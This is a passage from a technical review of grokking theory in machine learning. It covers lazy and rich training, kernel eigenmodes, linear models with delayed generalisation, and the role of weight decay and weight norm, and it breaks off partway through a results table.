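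The loss depends on α and σ only through the product ασ², and the factor 1/σ² changes only the speed of training, so two runs with the same ασ² follow the same path in u. Doubling the initial weights has the same effect on the path as quadrupling the output scale. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the relative change in the weights and the final test loss also depended mainly on this product.

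Weight decay breaks the equivalence. A decay of strength κ adds the term −κu, which has no factor of 1/σ², so decay is σ² times as strong relative to the loss gradient. If two networks have the same ασ² but one starts with weights eight times as large, decay is 64 times as strong in that network, relative to the gradient. Experiments that combine large initial weights with weight decay therefore change both ασ² and the relative strength of decay.

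Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the different ways of making training lazy into a single ratio. Their model has one input, one output and p hidden neurons without any curvature:

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{p}a_ib_i, \qquad f^*(x) = Sx$$

The target is the slope S, and Z divides the output, so a larger Z means a smaller output scale. The gradient for each $a_i$ is proportional to $b_i$, and the other way round. Large weights therefore make their partners change faster, and small differences between neurons can grow into large ones. How far this goes depends on the weight-to-target ratio, $\Sigma_0/S$, where

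$$\Sigma_0 = \frac1Z\sum_i\frac{a_i(0)^2+b_i(0)^2}{2}$$

Nam and colleagues solve the model exactly. If the output starts at zero, training multiplies every sum $a_i+b_i$ by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ and divides every difference $a_i-b_i$ by it, with a final value of

$$\gamma = \frac{S}{\Sigma_0}+\sqrt{1+\frac{S^2}{\Sigma_0^2}}$$

At a ratio of 10, γ is 1.105, so the sums grow by 5 per cent and the network hardly changes. At a ratio of 0.1, γ is about 20 and the sums grow to 4.5 times their initial size. Smaller initial weights, a smaller output scale and larger labels all lower the ratio. So do smaller inputs, because the slope has to be steeper to produce the same labels. With weights of ±1 and the usual choice Z = √p, $\Sigma_0$ equals √p, so a wider network is lazier.

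Nam and colleagues then tried the four remedies on a four-layer network that groks when trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from initial weights five times the usual size. Each remedy removed the delay, which supports the idea of a common cause, although these runs also used Adam and weight decay.

The solvable model cannot grok, because it has a single slope to learn and is right everywhere once it fits the training data. It explains why four different changes have the same effect on the features, but not how the features affect generalisation. The ratio also ignores how the weights are distributed between layers. Nam and colleagues cite an experiment by Kunin and colleagues in which shrinking only the token embeddings of a transformer, which make up less than 6 per cent of its weights, made it grok much sooner.

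### Why initial features fail on modular addition

The polynomial task was designed to suit the initial features badly. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that lazy training also generalises badly on the task where Power and colleagues discovered grokking, unless the network sees a large share of the table.

Their proof uses a symmetry. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and its initial weights are random and independent, so nothing distinguishes one symbol from another. Renaming the symbols throughout the data therefore produces the same trained network with the names changed. This makes addition exactly as hard to learn as any shuffled version of the addition table, which fits Gu and colleagues' finding that networks still grok on shuffled tables.

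For a kernel method this is a severe restriction. It has to choose its kernel before it sees the data, and its output on any input x is a weighted sum

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i K(x,x_i)$$

with one term for each of the n training examples. (The λ's here are the weights in the sum, not eigenvalues.) These sums span at most n dimensions. The shuffled tables are so numerous and so different from one another that no space of few dimensions comes close to most of them. Since the kernel treats all of them alike, it does badly on ordinary addition too.

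Mohamadi and colleagues make this precise for two versions of the task. In the regression version, the input is a triple (a, b, c) and the network has to indicate whether a + b = c modulo p, which gives p³ possible examples. In the classification version, the input is a pair (a, b) and the network has to choose c, which gives p² examples. In both versions, any such kernel method trained on less than a certain fraction of all possible examples has, on average, at least half the squared error of a predictor that always outputs zero. This fraction does not shrink as p grows. Yet a wide enough network in the lazy regime can fit its training set perfectly.

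A network outside the lazy regime can generalise from fewer examples. If it fits the training data while its largest weight stays small, the number of examples it needs for regression grows roughly as p², out of p³ possible examples. For classification, the number grows roughly as $p^{5/3}$, out of p² possible examples, provided the network also separates the right answer from the others by a wide enough margin. The classification experiments used $2p^{5/3}$ examples, which is 41 per cent of the possible examples for p = 113 and 26 per cent for p = 433, and the networks generalised in both cases.

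These theorems don't fully explain grokking, for two reasons. First, the lower bound concerns squared error, and a network can have a large squared error even when its highest output is always the right answer. Mohamadi and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold for accuracy but have not proved one. Second, they prove that good solutions with small weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. It did in their experiments, with a slight penalty on the largest weight.

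They also varied the initial weight scale. Smaller initial weights reduced the gap between training and test accuracy and eventually closed it, as the lazy account predicts. But both accuracies then improved more slowly, and the network reached good test accuracy later than one that grokked. A shorter delay can therefore come from slower fitting of the training set, not only from faster generalisation.

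### The transformer sweep and its problem

Kumar and colleagues also varied the output scale α of a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, the network studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and at α = 0.15 the delay almost vanished. They took this as evidence that laziness controls grokking well beyond the polynomial task.

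*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) identifies a flaw in this kind of sweep. Dividing the learning rate by α² makes sense for squared error and plain gradient descent, where the gradient grows roughly as α². The transformer was trained with cross-entropy, a loss that turns the outputs into probabilities, and with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a factor of α largely cancels out and the steps need no correction. Dividing by α² anyway gives a run with α = 0.15 a learning rate 44 times that of a run with α = 1. Common implementations of AdamW multiply weight decay by the learning rate, so each step also shrinks the weights 44 times as much.

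Either change could remove the delay even if laziness played no part. Singh and colleagues raised the learning rate and the weight decay separately, and the transformer generalised sooner each time. They then ran the output-scale sweep with the 1/α² rule and reproduced the trend that Kumar and colleagues reported. When they instead fixed the learning rate at 0.001, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger output scale generalised sooner.

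Under cross-entropy, a larger α also makes the predicted probabilities more extreme, and Singh and colleagues attribute the reversed trend to this effect. The reversal therefore does not show that lazier transformers grok faster, but the original sweep is no longer good evidence that laziness sets the delay in transformers. The polynomial sweep is unaffected because it used squared error and plain gradient descent, for which the rule is correct.

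### What changes the features after the network has fitted its data?

Kumar and colleagues show that late feature learning can delay generalisation, but they give no formula for the length of the delay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derives one for networks trained with squared error and weight decay.

Weight decay stops the network from fitting its labels exactly. In a two-layer network without bias terms, while the NTK is roughly constant, the fraction of a label component that remains as error in a mode with eigenvalue λ settles at

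$$\frac{2\kappa}{\lambda+2\kappa}$$

where κ is the strength of the decay. With κ = 0.001, a mode with λ = 1 keeps 0.2 per cent of its component as error, while a mode with λ = 0.001 keeps 67 per cent. The leftover error is thus concentrated, relative to the labels, in the modes that the initial features represent badly.

This error then changes the kernel. Pracher and colleagues follow a single mode that matters for the task, with label component y, and obtain approximately

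$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = 2\kappa\left(\frac{ay}{\lambda+2\kappa}-\lambda\right)$$

The number a measures how strongly correcting the error in this mode increases its eigenvalue. The remaining error increases λ, while weight decay reduces it. When λ has grown enough, the network's answers on new inputs become correct. Because κ multiplies the whole right-hand side, the delay in training steps is roughly inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay. If λ starts larger, it has less far to grow, so better initial alignment should shorten the delay, as Kumar and colleagues claim.

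Pracher and colleagues trained an 84 by 90 grid of networks on addition modulo 23, varying the learning rate and weight decay. Among the networks that grokked, the time at which test accuracy reached 10 per cent followed the predicted proportionality. A smaller grid of transformers showed the same pattern at a threshold of 80 per cent. But the timing alone is weak evidence for feature learning because, as they point out, linear models with weight decay follow the same rule. Their measurements of the NTK on addition modulo 97 provide more specific support. Wave-like patterns matching the structure of the task continued to sharpen after training accuracy was high. The derivation also rests on the assumptions that a is positive and that the modes hardly interact.

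Weight decay cannot explain every case of grokking. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial network grokked without it, as did a network trained on modular addition whose weight norm grew during training. In those runs, the remaining training error must come from labels the network has not finished fitting.

Kumar and colleagues call the transition from lazy to rich training "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism", partly because the transformer soon departed from its linear approximation and still grokked. The transition is sufficient only together with the other two conditions. With unlimited data, training and test loss are the same quantity, so even a late change in the features could not separate them.

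## Can generalisation be delayed in a model whose features never change?

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training changes the weights but not the features, so the NTK stays constant and, with squared error, the mode equation holds exactly. If such a model can grok, then delayed generalisation does not require the move from lazy to rich training that Kumar and colleagues describe.

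### Two modes at fixed rates

Suppose the NTK has two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.01. The loss depends on the square of each mode, which falls to 1 per cent of its starting value at time ln(100)/(2λ), or about 2.3 for the fast mode and 230 for the slow one.

Now let the fast mode start at size 1 on the training set and the slow mode at 0.05. Let the test output depend only on the slow mode, magnified 20 times. The losses are then

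$$L_{\text{train}} = \tfrac12\left(e^{-2t} + 0.0025\,e^{-0.02t}\right), \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \tfrac12\,e^{-0.02t}$$

The training and test losses both start at about 0.5. The training loss falls to 1 per cent of its starting value by time 2.4, when the test loss has fallen by only 5 per cent. The test loss takes until time 230 to reach 1 per cent of its starting value. An optimiser that made both modes shrink equally fast would remove this delay.

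Amir proves the general version. Let the fast and slow modes have sizes a and b and eigenvalues $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_s$, and let c be the magnification on the test set. The delay between the training loss reaching ε and the test loss reaching δ is at least

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda_s}\ln\frac{c^2b^2}{2\delta} - \frac{1}{2\lambda_f}\ln\frac{a^2}{2\varepsilon-b^2}$$

With everything else fixed, this grows without limit as $\lambda_s$ approaches zero. The theorem assumes gradient flow from zero weights, a constant NTK, and a test output that depends only on the slow mode. It also assumes that the slow mode's share of the training loss, b²/2, is below ε from the start.

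That last assumption matters a lot. If both losses must fall to 0.01 per cent of their starting values, the slow mode delays the training loss too. The training loss reaches this threshold at time 161 and the test loss at time 461. The delay is longer than before, but the test loss now takes about 3 times as long as the training loss instead of 95 times.

The magnification is also a strong assumption, since it means a feature is barely present in the training inputs and prominent in the test inputs. Amir chooses the test outputs to make this true, so the theorem shows that such a delay is possible, but not that ordinary data would produce it.

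### How a random sample creates slow modes

The linear model of Levi and colleagues has slow modes of this kind even though its training and test inputs come from the same distribution. A linear "student" learns to copy a fixed linear "teacher" from N examples, each with d independent Gaussian inputs. If D is the difference between the student's and the teacher's weights, the losses are

$$L_{\text{train}} = D^{T}\Sigma D, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = |D|^2$$

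where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. Over the whole distribution the inputs vary equally in all directions, so every direction of D counts equally on test data. In a finite sample they vary less in some directions by chance. A direction with eigenvalue ν has weight ν in the training loss, and its squared error shrinks as $e^{-4\eta\nu t}$, where η is the learning rate. The directions that the student learns slowly are therefore the ones that hardly affect the training loss.

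The unevenness depends on the ratio q = d/N. When q is below 1 and the sample is large, the eigenvalues lie between (1 − √q)² and (1 + √q)². For a learning rate of 0.01 and a squared-error threshold of 0.001 for counting an answer as correct, the equations of Levi and colleagues give roughly these values:

| d/N | Smallest eigenvalue | Test loss ÷ training loss, late in training | Steps to 95% training accuracy | Steps to 95% test accuracy |
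|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 270 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 12 | 720 | 1,160 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 380 | 2,400 | 23,000 |

For very small thresholds, they derive a formula for the delay between the two accuracies:

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{1}{2\eta(1-\sqrt q)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt q}$$

The delay vanishes when there are many more examples than dimensions and diverges as q approaches 1. That point is the interpolation threshold, beyond which the model can fit any labels at all. (At the threshold used in the table, the formula is too high for q = 0.9. It gives 56,000 steps instead of about 20,000.)

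Above q = 1, the training inputs do not vary in some directions, and the test loss stalls at 1 − 1/q of its starting value. A small weight decay halves the remaining error by erasing the student's random initial weights in those directions, but the student still does not learn the teacher's weights there. Removing leftover initial weights can nevertheless be enough to produce grokking. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that linear regression with weight decay can grok. The model first reaches the solution it would have found without decay, then drifts to the smallest weights that fit the data. How well it finally generalises depends on that second solution.

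A longer delay after enlarging the initial weights is not enough to show that a network has become lazier, because enlarging them also lengthens the delay in a linear model, which is always lazy. In this model, multiplying the student's initial weights by s multiplies both losses by (1 + s²)/2, which has the same effect as making the accuracy threshold stricter by that factor. When s is 8, the threshold is effectively 32.5 times as strict, and the delay is longer.

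### A test loss that rises before it falls

In Levi and colleagues' model the test loss can only fall. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) describes a classification problem with a delay and a rising test loss. The data are two clouds of points with opposite labels. One coordinate separates the clouds, and the other d coordinates are noise. The model is logistic regression, a linear model trained with cross-entropy. To generalise, it must make the weight on the informative coordinate much larger than the weights on the noise.

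The outcome depends on whether the noise coordinates alone could separate the training examples. In large random samples, they almost always can when d/N is above 1/2 and almost never can when it is below. Above 1/2, the noise weights keep growing in proportion to the informative weight, and test accuracy never reaches 100 per cent. Below 1/2, the noise weights settle at finite values while the informative weight grows roughly as the logarithm of time, so test accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

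Just below 1/2, the noise nearly separates the sample, so the noise weights settle at very large values and the informative weight needs a long time to overtake them. Beck and colleagues solved a simplified version with two training points. If the noise weights settle quickly, the times at which the test and training losses reach the same small value have a ratio of about

$$2\exp\left(\tfrac12\ln^2(1-2q)\right)$$

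At q = 0.495 this is in the tens of thousands. The noise must also be strong relative to the distance between the clouds. Otherwise, the noise weights grow too slowly for the model to fit the training data with them first.

In runs with 40,000 examples, the test loss rose before it fell, and the effect was strong only when q was close to 1/2. Under plain gradient descent, test accuracy began to rise at once, whereas in Power and colleagues' experiments it stayed flat for a long time. With Adam, 4,000 examples and q = 0.495, test accuracy stayed at 50 per cent before rising. Beck and colleagues regard this difference as superficial, because Adam reaches large noise weights sooner.

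### Signal strength and the starting point

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, separate several influences on the delay in a similar problem. The label is 1 or −1. One "core" feature equals the label multiplied by a small signal strength ε, and d noise features have standard deviation 1. The model is

$$f = u\,v\,x_{\text{core}} + w\cdot z$$

where z is the list of noise features. Training with squared error quickly adjusts the noise weights w to accidental correlations in the sample. The core's contribution, θ = εuv, grows slowly because a weak signal produces small gradients. For q below 1, a small ε and no weight decay, the time to reach a chosen test accuracy is approximately

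$$T \approx \frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-q)}\,\ln\frac{(1-\theta_0)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\delta)}$$

Here θ₀ is the initial value of θ, and δ is the value that θ must reach. For 95 per cent accuracy at q = 0.9, δ is 0.83. With ε = 0.01 and θ₀ = 0.01, the delay is about 3,100 units of time. Making θ₀ ten times smaller adds about 1,150 units. In experiments with 400 examples and 360 noise features, the delay did grow in proportion to ln(1/θ₀). In the formula, the delay for a given θ₀ is inversely proportional to signal strength.

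Moving closer to the interpolation threshold slows the learning of the core feature. It also makes the noise weights larger, so θ must come closer to 1 before test accuracy is high. A model near the threshold can therefore have learned most of the core feature and still generalise badly. Weight decay lengthens the delay in this model, and too much of it prevents generalisation. For example, with ε = 0.01 and q = 0.9, a decay of 0.001 kept test accuracy below 95 per cent.

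This is not strictly a fixed-feature model. Its output is linear in the inputs, but the gradient for u is proportional to v and vice versa, so the NTK changes as u and v grow. That change doesn't cause the delay. If a single weight replaces the product uv, the NTK is constant and θ approaches 1 at the rate ε²(1 − q). In the same example, reaching 95 per cent accuracy then takes about 177,000 units of time.

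### One classifier, two test sets

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, find delayed generalisation in a linear classifier trained on data with a clear gap between the classes. The classifier has a bias, a constant added to its output. The correct boundary passes through the origin, so the bias should be negligible compared with the weights.

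All the examples influence the bias early in training, but later the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, have the most influence. If one class has more support vectors, the bias b moves towards a nonzero constant. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/|w|, and the weight norm |w| grows only logarithmically, so the boundary moves away from the origin and then returns very slowly. Vedantam and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the time to generalise is at least exponential in the size of the bias.

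Whether this matters depends on the test set. Accuracy reached 100 per cent within about 100 epochs on test points drawn from the same distribution as the training set. On points concentrated near the boundary, accuracy rose, dipped and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. When Vedantam and colleagues trained a deep network to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s, the output bias followed the support vectors as predicted, but ordinary test accuracy stayed near 100 per cent throughout. They acknowledge that they did not observe grokking in its usual form. Their result is weak evidence about modular arithmetic, where the training and test sets are random parts of the same table.

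### Is this the same phenomenon?

Levi and colleagues call the jump in accuracy an artefact and see no transition from memorisation to understanding in their model. One could even object that a model whose training and test losses both fall smoothly, one lagging the other, has little in common with a network that learns a rule.

The objection is right about the suddenness. Amir constructs a fixed-feature classifier whose test accuracy rises from 0 to 100 per cent in an arbitrarily short time while its test loss hardly changes. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, every test input switches from the wrong class to the right one at about time 69, within an interval shorter than 10⁻¹². Amir chose the outputs to produce this and does not claim that real networks behave the same way. But the example shows that a sudden rise in accuracy is poor evidence that a model has just found a rule.

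The delay itself is harder to dismiss, because it also appears in the losses. In Levi and colleagues' model, accuracy depends only on the loss, so the times in the table are also the times at which each loss falls to 0.00025. At q = 0.9, the test loss takes almost ten times as long as the training loss to reach that value.

A better reason for doubt is the shape of the test curve. In Levi and colleagues' model, the two losses obey

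$$\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{dt} = -4\eta\,L_{\text{train}}$$

so the test loss falls from the first step, and falls fastest at the start. The model therefore cannot reproduce the long rise in validation loss in the division run of Power and colleagues, whereas logistic regression near its critical point can at least reproduce a rise and a later fall.

Even there, the informative coordinate is already one of the inputs, and the model only has to give it enough weight. A network that learns modular addition, by contrast, develops a new representation of the numbers. Linear models grok if the word means a long delay between good training and good test performance, but not if it applies only when a model discovers a new representation. Under that narrower definition, we can't tell from learning curves alone that any network has grokked.

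### What remains open for modular arithmetic

These models prove that generalisation can be delayed even when features do not change. Several of them also generalise late without weight decay or an adaptive optimiser. These results do not establish what causes the delay in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic.

On that task, the lower bound that Mohamadi and colleagues proved for lazy training suggests that a linear model built on a network's initial features would generalise badly however long it trained. But the theorem covers only squared error. It also applies only when the training set is below some share of the table, which it doesn't specify, so it may not cover training on half the table, as Power and colleagues did.

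Beck and colleagues conjecture that the smallest share of the table from which Power and colleagues' networks could generalise is a critical point, like the ratio of 1/2 in their own analysis, near which training becomes slow. The conjecture is compatible with feature learning, since the features might change slowly near such a point. Beck and colleagues also suggest applying their analysis to the features in a network's last layer, treated as inputs to a linear classifier. This would explain the delay in a transformer only if the network already had useful features by the time it fitted its training data, and only the output weights still had to adjust.

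## Is grokking a recovery from overfitting, driven by weight decay?

The overfitting explanation combines three claims. The training set is too small for the network's capacity, so many settings of the weights fit it and most of them generalise badly. The network first reaches one of these bad settings, and weight decay then slowly moves it to one that generalises.

These claims need separate evidence, because a network can generalise late even if some of them are false. In the linear model of Levi and colleagues, when there are more examples than dimensions, only the teacher's weights fit the training data exactly. The student therefore has no solution that merely memorises the data, yet it still generalises late. In the main run of Power and colleagues, the network fit its training data long before it generalised, but there was no weight decay to undo the overfitting.

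### Loss at a fixed weight norm

Liu and colleagues fix the weight norm, search for the direction of the weights with the lowest training loss, and record the training and test loss there. To keep the norm fixed, they rescale the weights after every training step. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high at small norms and then near zero. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near some norm $w_c$. They call this mismatch the LU mechanism.

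A network that starts well above $w_c$ fits its training data without having to shrink its weights, so it stops where the test loss is high. The gradient of the training loss is then almost zero, and weight decay of strength κ is the main force left. The norm shrinks from its initial value $w_0$ as $w_0e^{-\kappa t}$ and reaches $w_c$ after

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With κ = 0.01, a network takes about 69 units if it starts at twice $w_c$ and about 230 if it starts at ten times $w_c$, and halving κ doubles both times.

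Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to copy another network of the same shape from 100 examples. They started it with weights twice the usual size. Without weight decay it did not generalise during the run, with a decay of 0.03 it generalised late, and with a decay of 1 it generalised sooner. The decay did not affect the number of steps to 95 per cent training accuracy, but the number to 95 per cent test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. When they started the network with weights half the usual size, it generalised quickly at every decay strength.

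The mismatch also depends on the amount of data. One network was trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When it trained on all 50,000 reviews, its training and test error curves had similar U shapes. With 1,000 reviews the curves separated, and large initial weights produced a weak form of grokking.

Networks grok on modular arithmetic from ordinary initial weights, so Liu and colleagues need a further argument for that case. They propose that $w_c$ depends on how the network represents the numbers. The later layers have to sort about p² cases if the representation is random, but only about p if it is well organised. Weights that suit a random representation are therefore too large for a well-organised one. In their run, the norm rose while the network overfitted, then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. Holding the norm at a small value throughout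 almost removed the delay.

One of Liu and colleagues' own results fits this explanation less well. A network that predicted a property of molecules grokked from enlarged initial weights with no weight decay. They infer some form of implicit regularisation, meaning a preference for simpler solutions that comes from the training method itself, but they do not identify it.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, raise a more basic objection. Many common networks are homogeneous, so multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies every output by $c^q$. This does not change which output is highest, so such a network can represent the same classifiers at every norm. The U shape must therefore come from which of these classifiers training finds, not from which ones the network can represent.

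### Two circuits in one network

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give a reason why weight decay might favour the solution that generalises. A circuit is their term for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, and an efficient circuit produces large outputs from small weights. Under cross-entropy, raising the output for the right answer keeps lowering the loss even after the model gets every training example right. Weight decay penalises the weights needed to do this, so the two pressures together favour the circuit that gives more output for a given weight norm.

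Their explanation has three ingredients. The network can contain a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that both fit the training data, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. They simulated this with two fixed lookup tables, one memorising and one generalising, and let gradient descent adjust their strengths, $w_M$ and $w_G$. With all three ingredients, the test loss fell late. When they made the generalising table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both strengths grew at the same speed, it fell immediately.

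A short calculation shows what weight decay does in this simulation. Let a circuit of strength 1 have norm $P_M$ or $P_G$. In a homogeneous network of q layers, a circuit of strength w then has norm $w^{1/q}P$. The training loss depends only on the sum $w_M + w_G$. If the squared norms of the circuits add, the network should reach a given sum at the lowest cost

$$P_G^2\,w_G^{2/q} + P_M^2\,w_M^{2/q}$$

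For q = 1, the best solution mixes the two circuits. If the memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the generalising one, the generalising circuit is four times as strong in the mixture. For q of 2 or more, the best solution uses only the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues likewise prove that their model allows both outcomes.

They also explain the difference in efficiency. A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, so it needs more norm as the training set grows, while a circuit that already gives the right answer for new examples does not. At some critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient. This comparison does not depend on the strength of weight decay, so changing that strength should not affect the critical size.

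The experiments used one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, whose full table has 12,769 entries. Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels to isolate memorisation. These networks needed a larger norm to produce a given output as the training set grew, whereas networks that had generalised did not. However, efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, and the best memorising circuits were more efficient than some generalising ones.

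The most striking prediction is *ungrokking*. Varma and colleagues took networks that had generalised perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same table. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to near zero. The drop was sharp and came at almost the same size for every strength of weight decay. This is good evidence that a network trained with weight decay on too little data tends to memorise, even when it has already learned the rule.

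Varma and colleagues also looked for *semi-grokking*, a late rise to middling test accuracy near the critical size. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least 6 clearly ended that way, one of them at 83 per cent. This is weaker support because the theory did not predict whether semi-grokking would occur, and other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more training.

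Efficiency explains which circuit dominates in the end, but not why that circuit develops slowly, a question Varma and colleagues leave open. Kumar and colleagues see little conflict with their own account on this point. They identify the memorising circuit with lazy training and the generalising circuit with feature learning, and dispute only that a smaller norm must be the reason the generalising circuit dominates.

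### What the theorems prove

Lyu and colleagues prove that weight decay can end a long lazy phase abruptly. They start a homogeneous network from weights σu, where u is a fixed list of numbers and σ is the initial weight scale. The network's initial output is zero, and they train it by gradient flow with a small weight decay κ.

Weight decay soon changes the norm a great deal, so the usual argument for lazy training, in which the weights hardly move, does not apply. Lyu and colleagues instead show that the *direction* of the weights hardly changes: they stay close to $\sigma e^{-\kappa t}u$. Write δ for the small change relative to u. The output is then approximately

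$$f \approx \left(\sigma e^{-\kappa t}\right)^{q}\,\nabla_\theta f(u,x)\cdot\delta$$

This is a linear model with fixed features, multiplied by a number that acts as an output scale. While that number is large, a tiny δ is enough to fit the training data, so the features stay fixed. Weight decay keeps reducing the number, which reaches 1 at time

$$t = \frac{\ln\sigma}{\kappa}$$

For an initial weight scale of 100, this is about 460 with a decay of 0.01 and about 4,600 with a decay of 0.001. Doubling the scale to 200 adds only 69 units when the decay is 0.01.

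The theorem describes the limit in which σ grows without bound while κ shrinks as a power of σ. Just before the switch, say at 90 per cent of this time, the network acts as the classifier with the largest margin that its initial features allow. The margin is the distance by which the training examples clear the boundary between classes, relative to the size of the weights. At some moment between the switch and 110 per cent of this time, the weights come close to a candidate for the largest margin that the whole network can achieve. A candidate satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be the best solution. For squared error, the network moves from the best fit with the initial features to a candidate for the fit with the smallest weights.

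Whether the switch improves test accuracy depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple network on inputs with 100,000 coordinates, of which only 3 affected the label. The early phase of training favours weights spread over many coordinates and would need on the order of 300,000 examples to generalise. The late phase favours a few large weights and needs on the order of 100. With 256 examples, the network grokked. They then built data that suited the early phase instead, and the same kind of network reached 100 per cent test accuracy before dropping to nearly 50 per cent, which they call "misgrokking". Weight decay therefore moves the network towards a particular kind of solution, which may be better or worse than the first, rather than removing overfitting as such.

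In another test, a model had to complete a 97 by 97 multiplication table from 5 per cent of its entries. It fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million. The test used an initial weight scale of 10, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, for which the formula gives 230,000 steps, the right order of magnitude.

When a network was trained on addition modulo 97 with plain gradient descent, larger initial weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the rise in test accuracy. Without weight decay, the network still eventually generalised perfectly, but test accuracy no longer rose sharply. In this setting, weight decay affects when and how abruptly the network generalises, but it is not necessary for generalisation.

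Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, drop the requirements of large initial weights and homogeneity. They consider gradient flow on a general loss F,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla F(\theta) - \kappa\theta$$

and let κ approach zero. At first the weights follow the path they would take without decay, until they reach a valley where F is flat. From a time of order 1/κ onwards, they drift along the valley in whichever direction reduces the norm fastest.

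The proof assumes that the valley is smooth and that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount across it. It also assumes that the weights would stay bounded without decay. The last assumption excludes classification with cross-entropy once the network separates the classes, because the weights would then grow without limit.

The theorem is about weights, not test loss, and the weights can change a lot with little effect on test loss. Suppose a model with two weights, a and b, outputs abx, and the target is x. Gradient flow with weight decay makes a² − b² shrink exactly as $e^{-2\kappa t}$. If a starts at 3 and b at 0, the model first fits the data with a ≈ 3.02 and b ≈ 0.33, and then drifts towards a = b = 1. The squared norm falls from 9.2 to 2, but the product ab stays at about 1, so the model's predictions stay almost the same. A falling norm improves generalisation only if the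 solution with the smaller norm computes a better function.

Boursier and colleagues observed such an improvement when a model filled in a 20 by 20 table from half its entries. The true table combined three simple patterns. The model first fitted the known entries with many patterns, and all but three of these faded during the slow phase.

### How long should the delay be?

The fullest attempt at a formula is Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. They state that, for ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, the delay in steps grows in proportion to

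$$\frac{1}{\eta\kappa}\,\ln\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}$$

The two norms are the network's norm when it has memorised the training data and its norm after it has generalised. The formula is the same as Liu and colleagues' estimate, apart from a constant factor and a different starting point. Across 293 runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and a parity task, the delay followed the predicted trends in weight decay, learning rate and norm ratio. A version of the formula predicted the delay with an average error of 35 per cent.

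The derivation is less well supported than the fit. It treats the network as linear in its weights after memorisation, but the condition that justifies this requires a width far above 2,000, and the experiments used 128. Truong and colleagues respond that an exponential curve fitted the shrinking norm almost perfectly, but this does not test linearity, because weight decay shrinks the norm exponentially in any network whose training gradient is small. Linearity is also an odd assumption for the period in which the network replaces one representation with another.

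The theory also assumes that the learning rate η is below κ/C, where C is the largest curvature of the training loss. The modular addition run of Lyu and colleagues used κ = 0.0001 and η = 0.002, so C would have to be below 0.05. Gradient descent normally stays stable up to C = 2/η, which is 1,000 for that run. The theory considers only strengths of decay at which the network leaves the memorising solution in finite time and can reach the other one, so part of the conclusion is already in the premises.

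In a later paper from the same group, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) controlled the norm directly. They first recorded the norm at which networks reached 90 per cent test accuracy on modular addition. With a modulus of 59, it stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the addition table used for training rose from 30 to 65 per cent. They then repeated the runs but rescaled the weights after each step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value. The networks generalised at every norm tested, which suggests that this value is not a threshold. For ρ between 0.85 and 1.15, the time to generalise grew as $e^{7.5\rho}$, so holding the norm 15 per cent above its usual value roughly tripled that time.

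A network can therefore generalise without its norm falling to a critical value, so the delay is not simply the time the norm takes to shrink. The norm still matters a lot, although rescaling the weights only once had little effect because training soon restored the norm. The relationship changed in transformers with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that the size of the weights no longer fixes the size of the outputs. This suggests that output size is what matters. If so, the clamping experiment cannot separate the effect of the weight norm from that of laziness. The norms tested also covered a narrow range compared with the doubled initial weights used by Liu and colleagues.

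In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) varied weight decay more widely. They trained four-layer networks on 20 per cent of the addition table modulo 97 for up to 400,000 steps, using gradient descent with momentum. The delay is the number of steps between reaching 99 per cent training accuracy and reaching 99 per cent test accuracy.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay (steps) | Decay × delay |
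|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
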